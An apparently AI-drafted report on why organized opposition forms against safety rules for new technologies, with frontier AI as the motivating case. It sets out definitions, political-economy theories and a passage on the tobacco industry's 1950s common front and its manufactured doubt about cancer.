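# When organized opposition forms against safety rules for emerging technologies

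## What counts as organized opposition to a safety rule?

Organized opposition to a safety rule is a sustained, collective effort to stop, weaken or replace a legal limit on a technology. Nearly every new rule annoys somebody, so comparing cases requires a definition that separates a campaign from annoyance. Rules on cigarettes and cryptocurrency faced organized opposition. The international ban on blinding laser weapons met very little resistance, and the American aviation industry asked for the first rules that bound it. The difference now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because organized opposition to rules on it formed in 2024 and 2025 and took part in the 2026 US elections.

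### Safety rules

A safety rule is a binding limit or duty meant to prevent a technology from harming health, security, the environment or people's savings. Savings are included because a financial technology can ruin its users without injuring anyone. A rule is binding if whoever breaks it risks a penalty, a lawsuit or exclusion from the market. Statutes and agency regulations qualify, as do treaties once states have joined them. Company pledges and industry codes do not, since a firm can drop them at will. Conditions attached to public funding are a borderline case because they bind only the people who take the money.

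Suppose a dozen firms start selling a countertop machine that mixes medicines at home from cartridges, and a wrong dose can kill. A legislator proposes a licence that requires an independent laboratory to test each model's dosing before the maker may sell it. The maker loses the licence if errors in use exceed a set rate. This licence is a safety rule, whereas a joint promise by the makers to run the same tests would be a voluntary code, however strict its wording.

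### The four marks of organized opposition

Opposition to a rule is organized when it has a standing organization, a shared argument, a shared demand, and money or staff that last beyond one vote. In the example, nine of the twelve makers found a Home Medicine Council, hire a director and two lawyers, and rent an office near the legislature. The council and its allies all argue that the licence would delay cheap medicine for people who live far from a pharmacy, and they all want a law that lets makers certify their own machines. Members pay yearly dues, so after the bill dies in committee, the council is still operating when the sponsor tries again the next spring.

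The reason for requiring an organization comes from the sociology of protest. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) defined a movement as "a set of opinions and beliefs in a population" in favour of some social change, and a countermovement as the opinions against it. They defined a movement organization as a formal body that adopts the preferences of a movement or countermovement as its goals and tries to achieve them. A movement can therefore exist without an organization, but conflict takes money and labour, which somebody has to pool.

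One of McCarthy and Zald's examples shows that people can share a grievance without organizing around it. Older Americans needed money for medical care before Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. But the groups that lobbied for the programme formed only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, organized them. McCarthy and Zald drew mostly on American organizations of the left, so applying their distinction between discontent and organization to an industry that resists a rule stretches it somewhat. Even so, widespread complaint is weak evidence that an organized campaign exists, and the people who build the campaign need not be the ones with the complaint.

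An argument is the reason opponents give, and a demand is the change in the law they ask for. Opponents can share a demand but have different arguments. Some makers may object to the cost of the licence and others to government interference in people's kitchens, while all of them ask for self-certification. Political scientists give more weight to the demand. Weible and Ingold, in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, describe such coalitions as alliances around a shared policy goal. That goal may be to block a rule, delay it, exempt small firms, or replace a strict local rule with a mild national one. A group can therefore sincerely favour regulation and still be organized opposition to a particular rule. A useful check is what would happen to the rule under debate if the group got what it asked for.

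To count as organized, opposition must have resources that last beyond the vote on the rule. A joint letter from twelve chief executives contains an argument and a demand, but it doesn't meet this criterion unless someone funds the next step.

These marks resemble a list that researchers who study policy-making already use. Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*, give a coalition five attributes: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability. They treat a coalition with all five as the ideal type and identify several subtypes that fall short of it. The four marks are stricter in one respect, because they require a standing organization, whereas a coalition can coordinate informally. The marks also separate the demand from the beliefs behind it, because opponents of a rule are fighting over a specific text.

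Research in this tradition generally recommends watching an issue for a decade or more before judging its coalitions, which is difficult with new technologies. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, studied new issues, where no policy exists yet and nobody is sure which level of government should act. They expected beliefs at that stage to be fluid and fragmented. They also expected people to work together because of a common opponent or a material interest, for example, rather than shared conviction, and earlier studies had suggested that such alliances might be short-lived. If that is right, a missing mark of organized opposition in the first year or two of a dispute means little, and an alliance that is vocal in the first year may not last until the third.

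### Three things that resemble it

Opposition to a safety rule is different from opposition to the technology, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a group of pharmacists campaigns to ban home medicine machines altogether. The group may have an office, a budget, an argument and a demand, just as the Home Medicine Council does, but it wants a stricter law. The best-known movement over genetically modified crops was of this sort, since it opposed the crops. Such a group may also oppose the licence, on the ground that it would make the machine respectable. Both groups then want the bill to fail, but for opposite reasons, so counting them together as "opponents" would be misleading.

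Lobbying by a single firm also differs from organized opposition. The largest maker might send its own lawyer to ask that the licence exempt machines already on sale. The firm has money and permanent staff, probably more than the council has. But it is lobbying for its own benefit and can stop once it has the exemption. It might welcome the licence if its smaller rivals would struggle to pass the test.

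Companies in the same industry can disagree about a safety rule, so "the industry" should not be treated as having one opinion. McCarthy and Zald remarked that writers on interest groups often confuse a group with the body that represents it, such as doctors with the American Medical Association. The Home Medicine Council can oppose the licence while three makers stay outside the council and one member quietly helps the sponsor draft the bill. The council's actions and each firm's actions are separate pieces of evidence.

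Public complaints alone are not organized opposition. Owners of the machines complain online, forty thousand people sign a petition, and the sponsor gets rude letters. These opinions are real and may cost the sponsor votes, but nobody collects dues, can negotiate for the complainers, or has the job of attending the next hearing. The Medicare example suggests that complaints can become organized opposition if someone pays to organize them.

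### Being organized and being right

Opponents of a safety rule can be right. The licence in the example might be badly drafted. If only one laboratory can run the test, and it can handle only three models a year, patients will go without medicine they could have had. The opponents can also be wrong, or even dishonest, if the council's members have seen the dosing errors in their own records and kept them quiet. The council has the same office and dues in both cases, so it counts as organized opposition whether or not it is right. The truth of an argument doesn't depend on whether the person making it was paid or sincere.

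This report examines why opposition forms, which is a separate question from whether it deserves to win. Possible causes include heavy costs to the firms a rule covers and disagreement among experts about the danger. Comparing cases can test these causes without settling the merits of each rule.

### Bills, agency rules and state laws

Opponents have to go where the rule is made, and in the United States that can be several places.

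A federal bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills fail, which helps opponents, who need to block a bill at only one stage. For example, the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Super PACs in Federal Elections* listed eight pending bills on super PACs, the independent election committees described below. Six years after super PACs first appeared, Congress had still passed no law specifically about them.

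A department or commission can write rules on a subject once Congress has given it the power to do so. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, sometimes holds hearings, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. It must send the final rule to both chambers of Congress and publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect, as the Federal Register's *Coordinated and Independent Expenditures* (2003) explained for one set of election rules. Opponents can file comments, sue, or ask Congress to overturn the rule. The process can take years. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, asked in December 2011 how it should adapt its rules to a Supreme Court decision of January 2010, and approved new ones in October 2014. Later officials can also rewrite a rule without a vote in Congress.

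A state law binds conduct within one state and needs approval only from that state's legislature and governor, or in some states from voters. A firm that sells nationwide could face a fight in each of the fifty legislatures, and a strict law in one large state can shape a product sold everywhere.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules. In the United States it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two main forms. Pre-emption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, for instance by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. It is implied when courts infer it because federal regulation covers the whole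 subject, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Congress might create its own licence for the medicine machine and let states demand more, which makes the federal standard a floor. If Congress forbids states to go further, the standard is a ceiling, and a state could not add yearly inspections. Congress might also bar state rules while setting a very weak federal rule, or none. A call for "one national rule" can therefore be a request for uniformity or a way to get rid of the strictest rules in force, and only the content of the federal rule shows which.

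Supporters of broad pre-emption argue that overlapping and contradictory state rules are costly for firms with national markets, and they point to the expertise of federal agencies. Critics argue that states should be able to experiment, that state governments are more closely accountable, and that state courts can compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that federal law leaves state health and safety rules in place, but in 2016 it dropped that presumption for statutes that expressly pre-empt state law. Courts can also find pre-emption that a statute does not spell out. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court held that a clause in a federal car safety law did not expressly block certain state lawsuits, but that federal law blocked them by implication.

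### Trade associations and super PACs

A trade association is a membership organization that firms in one line of business fund, usually through dues. Its staff follow bills, lobby legislators, comment on draft agency rules, pay for research and advertising, and go to court. An industry with a trade association is already organized before any rule appears. The association also lets a firm back an unpopular position without putting its own name on it. But the staff can press hard only for what the main members will accept.

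A super PAC (political action committee) is an election committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give any to candidates. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court decisions. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend freely on election advertising, and in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to committees that only spend independently of candidates. A traditional PAC may take no more than $5,000 a year from an individual and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may accept any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but nothing from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks.

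The spending has to be independent. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as spending on advertising that plainly urges a candidate's election or defeat and that the buyer did not plan with a candidate or party. The Home Medicine Council's super PAC could spend millions against the sponsor of the licence, but it could not ask the sponsor's rival which towns to advertise in, or run a script at the rival's request. Each advertisement must name the committee that paid for it, but it need not mention medicine machines and can attack the sponsor over taxes or crime. The committee must report its donors, although a donor may be an organization that does not disclose its own funders.

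The law governing these committees is still changing. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that the ban on coordination still applies to super PACs. Maine has tried to cap gifts to super PACs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, sided with the groups that sued to stop the cap (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, 2025). A federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments in the case in July 2026 (Miller, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, 2026).

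A super PAC is stronger evidence that opposition has lasting resources if it keeps its staff and carries its money over into the next election. Its existence alone does not prove this. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that a super PAC active in one election may be diminished or gone by the next, and that a few groups usually account for most of the spending.

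## What do theories of politics say should make opponents organize?

Most theories of why opponents organize start from the fact that fighting a rule costs money, while its defeat benefits everyone it would have bound, including those who gave nothing. Economists and political scientists have asked which groups can raise the money and which industries would want to. Sociologists have asked when one movement's progress provokes an opposing one. Most of the recent evidence comes from climate policy, where researchers can trace companies' donations and memberships and occasionally read their internal emails.

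### The free-rider problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest may not organize to pursue it. When a joint effort benefits every member of a group, each member does best by letting the others contribute. If enough members reason this way, the effort fails, even though all of them wanted it to succeed. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

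Suppose a safety rule will cost $1 billion a year, and a campaign costing $10 million would stop it. If five firms bear the cost equally, each stands to lose $200 million a year. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still be $190 million better off after the first year, so the campaign will probably happen even if the other four contribute nothing. If they split the bill equally, each pays $2 million. With only five firms, each can also see who hasn't paid, and they will need one another's help again.

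If the same cost fell on 50,000 people instead, each would lose $20,000 a year, and an equal share of the campaign would be only $200. The group would still save $100 for every dollar it spent, as the five firms would. But nobody would spend $10 million to save $20,000, and a single gift of $200 would make almost no difference. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, the gift adds 0.002 percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to the giver. A firm's $2 million adds 20 percentage points, which is worth $40 million to the firm.

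Large groups do sometimes organize despite this arithmetic. Olson argued that lasting groups offer members something extra, such as insurance or a trade journal, and use the dues to pay for lobbying. A patron can also support a group, as the AFL-CIO did for older Americans before Medicare. And some people give because they believe in the cause. Steady money seems to matter, whatever its source. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a comparison of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights but that the side with more stable revenue kept growing longer.

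The free-rider problem also weakens the supporters of a safety rule, because the rule would usually protect many people and each of them would gain only a little.

### Concentrated and spread costs

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Each of the four combinations has its own kind of politics. The examples in the table come from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

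| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest group politics: telecommunications policy | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: federal works on rivers and harbours | Majoritarian politics: increases in welfare payments |

Most safety rules fall in the same category as closing a tax loophole, because a few firms pay and many people become slightly safer. Wilson called the politics of such rules entrepreneurial because they need someone, perhaps a legislator or a journalist, to take up the cause of people too scattered to press it themselves. The licence for home medicine machines is an example, since twelve makers would pay for the testing and every patient would benefit.

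However, the table treats the few who pay as a single bloc, even though some of them may expect a net gain.

### Industries that ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, went further and argued that industries usually want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that governments, unlike firms, can compel people, and that an industry can use this power to keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. An industry will often prefer this help to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

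Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and were less threatened by trucks.

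A safety rule can work in the same way. If the medicine licence requires a costly laboratory test, it will keep some new makers out, and the established ones may welcome it. Stigler regarded plainly burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions. Treating them as exceptions is too strong a general claim about safety rules, because his main evidence concerned entry, prices and quotas, and firms that expected to gain from a rule would have no reason to spend millions on defeating it. His argument is more useful for asking, in each case, whether the rule would shut out anybody's rivals.

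### When a costly rule helps one firm

A rule that raises every firm's costs can still increase one firm's profits. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) models this with two firms. The firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who then decides how strict the rule will be. Each firm then chooses how much to produce, and both sell at the resulting market price. A stricter rule raises both firms' costs, but by less for a firm with "green capital", Kennard's term for any advantage in adjusting, such as newer equipment or a long-term contract for clean power.

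In an invented example, firms A and B make identical medicine machines at a cost of $400 each. The market price starts at $1,000 and falls by $10 for every thousand machines sold in a year. If each firm chooses its best output given what the other is producing, each sells 20,000 machines at $600 and earns $4 million. Then a testing rule adds $20 to the cost of each of A's machines, because A already owns a laboratory, and $100 to the cost of each of B's. After both firms adjust their output, the price settles at $640. B now sells 14,000 machines and earns $1.96 million, while A sells 22,000 and earns $4.84 million, so A should lobby for the rule.

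A small cost advantage isn't enough to make A support the rule. If the rule adds $60 to A's costs and $90 to B's, A's profit falls to $3.61 million and B's to $2.56 million, so both firms would oppose it. In this example, A gains only when B's extra cost is more than twice A's. The factor of two depends on the invented numbers and the shape of the market, but Kennard reaches a similar general result, that firms lobby for a costly rule only when they have a significant cost advantage over their competitors.

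Kennard describes how Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electric utility, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007. The aluminium industry split over a national bill in 2009 that would have capped carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. Alcoa, which had contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, supported the bill. Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned almost only coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. In Kennard's statistical tests, firms were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors expected high costs. The tests estimated each firm's costs from geography, so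 they are rougher than the examples.

Earlier regulation can also give companies an advantage when new rules arrive. *The home state effect* (Meckling and Trachtman, 2023) examines lawsuits against the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on emissions from power stations. Electric utilities based in states with stronger climate policies were less likely to oppose the plan and more likely to support it. Many had already paid to comply with their own state's rules, so a national rule would cost them less and might burden competitors elsewhere. Some also had reason to stay on good terms with the state governments that regulated them. For utilities' membership of lobbying coalitions, home-state politics seemed to matter more than the costs already paid.

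### Opposing, hedging and breaking ranks

A firm's public position also depends on whether it thinks a rule is coming. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) classified firms by whether they expect to gain or lose from a rule and whether they perceive the pressure for regulation as high or low. The combinations give four strategies, which he called opposition, hedging, support and non-participation.

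A firm's position plausibly depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from a rule and how much pressure there is to regulate. A firm that expects to lose will oppose the rule if pressure is low. If pressure is high, it will hedge by backing a mild rule in the hope of avoiding a strict one. A firm that expects to gain will support a rule that is within reach, but may stay out of the debate when a rule is unlikely. Meckling studied the making of the European Union's emissions trading scheme and concluded that hedging was becoming more common. Hedging makes opponents hard to count because it looks like support in public.

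Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, applied similar reasoning to whole industries. An industry may unite against a rule, unite behind it, or splinter, with some firms leaving the common position to support the rule. Drahos argued that the outcome depends on the cost of the rule, how inevitable it looks, and pressure from investors, campaigners, politicians and other firms.

The evidence comes from Drahos's study of American oil and gas companies and federal limits on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. The Obama administration adopted the limits in 2016, the Trump administration rescinded them, and they returned under Biden. Companies therefore had to take a position on much the same rule under three presidents. Drahos conducted 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, including 13 with senior company representatives and 15 with trade association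 officials. Drahos also read thousands of pages of internal documents, released by a congressional inquiry, from four oil majors and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's most influential trade association.

Under Obama, the trade associations and more than thirty individual companies publicly opposed the limits or asked for weaker ones. A few companies told regulators or their trade associations that they favoured federal regulation, but none said so publicly. Under Trump, twelve companies publicly supported federal limits, starting with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor, while nearly all the trade associations backed the repeal. Under Biden, API itself endorsed federal regulation. By then Congress needed only a simple majority to restore the limits, and API's internal documents mention gaining "a seat at the table".

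The companies that kept quiet under Obama feared breaking ranks over methane because oil companies need one another in many other disputes, and a dissenter could lose influence in all of them. Chief executives lobbied one another directly, and trade associations could shut dissenters out of meetings. One executive said many in the industry regarded dissenters as "heretics". Companies also feared that supporting a modest rule would lead to a stricter one. The same executive called the limits "the camel's nose under the tent". They covered only new wells at first, but adopting them obliged the government to regulate the far larger number of existing wells.

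By Trump's presidency, it had become cheaper to find and fix leaks, and some large companies were already doing it. Investors were also pressing much harder. In late 2015, a group of 37 investors with $100 billion in assets wrote to oil and gas companies about methane. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion were asking companies to support federal limits. Small operators felt almost none of this pressure. Some executives accused the majors of "culling the herd", or using regulation to drive out smaller competitors, the behavior Kennard's model predicts. Interviewees from the companies that supported the limits denied it, but both sides have a stake in the question.

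Methane was an easy issue for an industry to split over, because companies can sell the gas they capture. Drahos expects industries to stay united where a rule imposes large costs. The companies that broke with the industry endorsed federal regulation in general, and it is unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted. The most useful finding for comparing cases is that an industry can appear united while its members disagree, so a large firm's silence is weak evidence that it opposes a rule.

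### Do a firm's owners matter?

Some firms may find the same cost harder to accept because of who owns them. Climate rules, like many safety rules, cost a firm money now, and any benefits to the firm come later. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) argued that managers who answer to impatient shareholders can't make that trade, so they will oppose the rules.

They tested the idea on American firms in energy and other heavily polluting industries from 2012 to 2020. They measured opposition by the percentage of a firm's donations to the two main parties that went to Republicans, because the parties had taken opposite sides on climate policy. They counted donations from the companies themselves, not executives' personal gifts. The sample contained 744 firms that gave money at some point in the period and 11,881 similar firms that did not, so the average score was only 1.19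 out of 100.

Companies listed on the stock market scored 0.90 points higher than comparable private ones. Firms in which one shareholder owned more than a quarter of the company scored about 1 point lower than firms with scattered owners, and this difference was much larger among listed companies. Among listed companies, opposition was higher where actively managed funds, which are under pressure to show quarterly profits, held more of the shares. It was also higher where the big index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held more, although some scholars had expected index funds to be patient owners because they cannot sell a company that stays in the index.

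The measure is crude because a company might give to Republicans for other reasons, such as taxes. Firms that gave nothing scored zero, as did firms that gave only to Democrats, so a high score may partly reflect a willingness to give at all. Finnegan and Meckling found the same pattern when they used membership of anti-climate coalitions and spending on lobbying instead, which makes the finding more credible. Their results are still correlations, and they could not control for profitability. Ownership made little difference among fossil fuel companies, probably because climate policy threatens their whole business whoever owns them. That suggests ownership matters most when a rule is costly but does not threaten a company's survival.

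### Movements that provoke opponents

Opposition to safety rules can also come from the public, and sociologists have studied how such opposition arises. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996) described countermovements as networks of people and organizations that care about the same issues as a movement but make competing demands on the state. According to Simin Fadaee's summary of their account, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), a countermovement is likely to appear when the original movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten the interests of some group, and when the opponents can find political allies. Opponents have little reason to organize against a movement that is making no progress.

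*Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) gives an example of this. In the 1960s and 1970s, American conservationists won laws that restricted the use of federal land. Between 1979 and 1983, ranchers and miners in the western states led the Sagebrush Rebellion, a protest against these laws. After winning the presidency in 1980, Ronald Reagan made James Watt, one of the rebellion's leaders, Secretary of the Interior. The rebellion's successor, the Wise Use movement, grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995, and several of its national organizations later campaigned against the Kyoto climate treaty.

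The three conditions are easy to find in hindsight, since nearly every contested law threatens some group's interests. They are more informative about cases where one was missing. They also fit safety rules imperfectly, because the people who want a rule may be a few officials or scientists rather than a movement.

Meyer and Staggenborg added that opposition is more likely to last if opponents can present the dispute as part of "larger value cleavages in society". Dosing tests may concern only twelve manufacturers, but millions of people could take an interest in whether the state may inspect what they do in their own kitchens. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate (2018)* argues that opposing voters turn out when organizations persuade them that a movement's victory would harm their own interests. A small industry can therefore get around the free-rider problem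 of large groups by paying to organize people who already agree with it. Brulle and Aronczyk describe how the public relations consultant E. Bruce Harrison did this in the 1970s by bringing contractors, corporations and labour unions into one coalition that campaigned to soften environmental laws.

### The threat has to be intermediate

Meyer and Staggenborg's account seems to conflict with Drahos's. If opponents organize when a movement shows signs of success, opposition should grow as a rule becomes more likely. But Drahos found that industries unite against rules that don't look inevitable and come to accept rules that do.

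The conflict disappears if opposition is strongest when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose again that a rule would cost $1 billion a year, and that a $10 million campaign halves the odds of its passing. If the rule had a 50 per cent chance, the campaign cuts that to about 33 per cent, which saves the group an expected $167 million for each year the rule would have been in force. The campaign saves only about $10 million a year if it cuts the chance from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent, and about $19 million if it cuts it from 98 per cent to about 96 per cent. Fighting the rule is therefore worth far more when the outcome is in doubt. When the rule is almost certain to pass, the group would probably do better to spend the money on shaping its details, which it can't easily do while trying to kill the rule.

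The methane case supports this reading. Drahos describes the inevitability of the limits as low under Obama, yet the administration was certain to adopt them. It was unclear whether the courts would uphold the limits and when they would apply to existing wells, so the industry faced a serious threat that it could still defeat or delay. Once the legal challenges had ended and a majority in Congress was ready to act, most of the industry changed its position. But likelihood doesn't explain why twelve companies supported the limits while the Trump administration was repealing them, when opposing them would have been easy. Drahos attributes their support mainly to investors and reputation.

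### Seven conditions and their signs

These arguments suggest seven conditions that should make organized opposition to a safety rule more likely. The theories support some of these conditions better than others.

Opponents should be most likely to organize when a rule's cost is heavy, falls on few, and is shared by all of them. The first condition follows from Wilson's table and from the methane case, where companies broke ranks partly because the limits had become cheap to meet. The second comes directly from Olson. The third comes from Stigler and Kennard, who both showed that a rule can divide an industry by helping some of its members against others. A heavy cost that falls on five firms may therefore produce no joint campaign if one of the five expects to profit.

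The condition that opponents have a winnable fight corresponds to an intermediate threat. The condition that they have political allies comes from Meyer and Staggenborg. Allies also affect how winnable a fight is, since a friendly president or committee chair can stop a rule that most legislators want. The condition that opponents have a public following rests on Meyer and Staggenborg's point about values. It may seem to contradict the condition that a rule's burden falls on only a few, but the two conditions concern different people. A small group of firms can supply money, while a large group of users or patients can supply votes and sympathetic witnesses.

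The idea that opponents organize when the harm is disputed has the least theoretical support. It rests on the observation that opposing a rule becomes embarrassing once the harm is obvious. Campaigners filmed methane pouring from a gas storage site at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, in October 2015, and satellites were making leaks harder to hide. Similarly, Brulle and Aronczyk say the chemical industry's attack on Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) failed partly because Carson had researched the dangers of pesticides so well. But opponents can also create doubt themselves. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, began a programme in 1989 to promote uncertainty about climate science.

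Each condition needs a sign that an observer can check without knowing whether opposition formed; otherwise the comparison is circular. Where possible, the sign should also come before the campaign. Public following and political allies are hardest to judge this way, because campaigns recruit both.

| Condition | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Heavy cost | The rule would ban, halt or sharply restrict the activity that provides most of the group's income or work. |
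| Few bearers | The actors who would pay most of the cost already belong to the same association or professional circle. |
| Shared cost | No leading member of the group already meets the proposed standard or sells a substitute. |
| Winnable fight | The rule has passed at least one formal stage, and an uncertain vote, signature or court ruling remains. |
| Public following | People whom the industry does not pay testify or write against the rule. |
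| Political allies | An officeholder with power over the rule publicly takes the opponents' side. |
| Disputed harm | When the rule is proposed, independent experts publicly disagree about how serious the danger is. |

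## How did cigarette companies build and then lose a common front?

American cigarette companies formed a common front in December 1953, ten years before any federal agency proposed health warnings on cigarettes, and kept it together until the 1990s. Historians know this campaign unusually well because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. The US government used many of them in a racketeering case it brought in 1999 and won in 2006. Its lawyers had to prove that the companies acted together, so the documents they chose probably make the industry look more united than it was.

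### From the cancer studies to the Frank Statement

In 1950 two teams, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, found more heavy smokers among hospital patients with lung cancer than among those without it. In late 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that tobacco tar painted on the skin of mice caused cancer. *Reader's Digest* and *Life* magazine brought the subject to millions of people who did not read medical journals.

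The Justice Department (2003) reconstructed the industry's response in its proposed findings of fact. In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams to the heads of seven other tobacco companies and a growers' organization, inviting them to plan a joint response. The companies met with staff from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December. Two weeks later they accepted the firm's campaign plan.

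Liggett, the maker of Chesterfield and then the country's third-largest cigarette company, did not take part. It believed that "the proper procedure is to ignore the whole controversy". This made some sense, since a loud denial would remind smokers of the charge. Liggett could also free-ride on any reassurance its competitors paid for, although there is no evidence that this was its motive.

The other companies had to settle how they would compete while denying the danger. According to the appeals court ruling in the racketeering case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), they agreed from the beginning that no manufacturer would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky. The agreement dealt with the problem in Kennard's model, where a rule that hurts a whole industry can still reward the firm that adapts most cheaply. A company with a better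 filter could have profited from the cancer scare, but any claim to be safer would have conceded that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous.

The companies kept only part of this agreement. According to the Justice Department, they promoted filtered cigarettes in the 1950s, and "low tar" ones after 1964, to smokers worried about their health. They marketed these products as safer, at first openly and later by implication. They did continue to maintain publicly that nobody had proved any cigarette harmful.

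John Hill, who ran Hill & Knowlton, had quit smoking for his health in the early 1940s. His firm wrote in a planning memo, "There is only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it." According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill thought advertising could not restore confidence because the public knew that advertisers were serving themselves. Scientists had a reputation for being disinterested, so Hill wanted the industry to sponsor research and find scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

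The campaign opened on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. According to documents from a later Florida lawsuit, quoted in *TIRC Announced*, the advertisement was meant to reach 43 million Americans. Nine manufacturers and five associations of growers and warehouse owners signed the statement. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", and promised to pay for independent research.

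The companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to distribute the money. The sugar industry had already set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. In 1958 the companies added the Tobacco Institute, which handled lobbying and publicity. Over four decades they paid it more than $600 million, or about $15 million a year, a small sum for a handful of very profitable firms.

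By 1958, the industry had standing organizations, steady funding and a shared argument. The companies had organized against a scientific finding and the fear it caused. They had no shared demand about safety rules because no government had yet proposed one that threatened their sales, but they were prepared when the rules came.

### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is an organized effort to make a scientific question look more open than it is. It succeeds if a smoker, a legislator or a juror concludes that the experts disagree and that a decision can wait, even if nobody is convinced that the product is safe. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product" and that it was "the means of establishing a controversy" (quoted in Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*). A senior Philip Morris executive later said the strategy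 gave smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke.

Rival companies could also easily share the argument that "more research is needed," because each could make it whatever its products contained. New studies could not refute it, because the companies could always ask for more. The two most common arguments against safety rules, that they cost too much and that they limit freedom, would both have required the industry to discuss the danger first.

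The method could work through honest scientists. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called industrial selection, in which a company finds researchers whose honest views happen to suit it, funds them, and leaves them alone. These researchers publish more, rise in their profession and make a minority view look more widely held. The tobacco industry also promoted sound research on other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos. Hill & Knowlton handled the publicity. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* mentions a newsletter that carried items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns".

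Some of the companies' own scientists had few doubts. The journalist Richard Kluger describes a November 1961 memorandum in which Helmut Wakeham, a research director at Philip Morris, reported that the laboratory had confirmed 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke, at least in trace amounts. Some people in the industry also thought the joint committee was doing a poor job. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes a 1958 Liggett document that described the committee as "thoroughly discredited" by constant repetition of "not proven".

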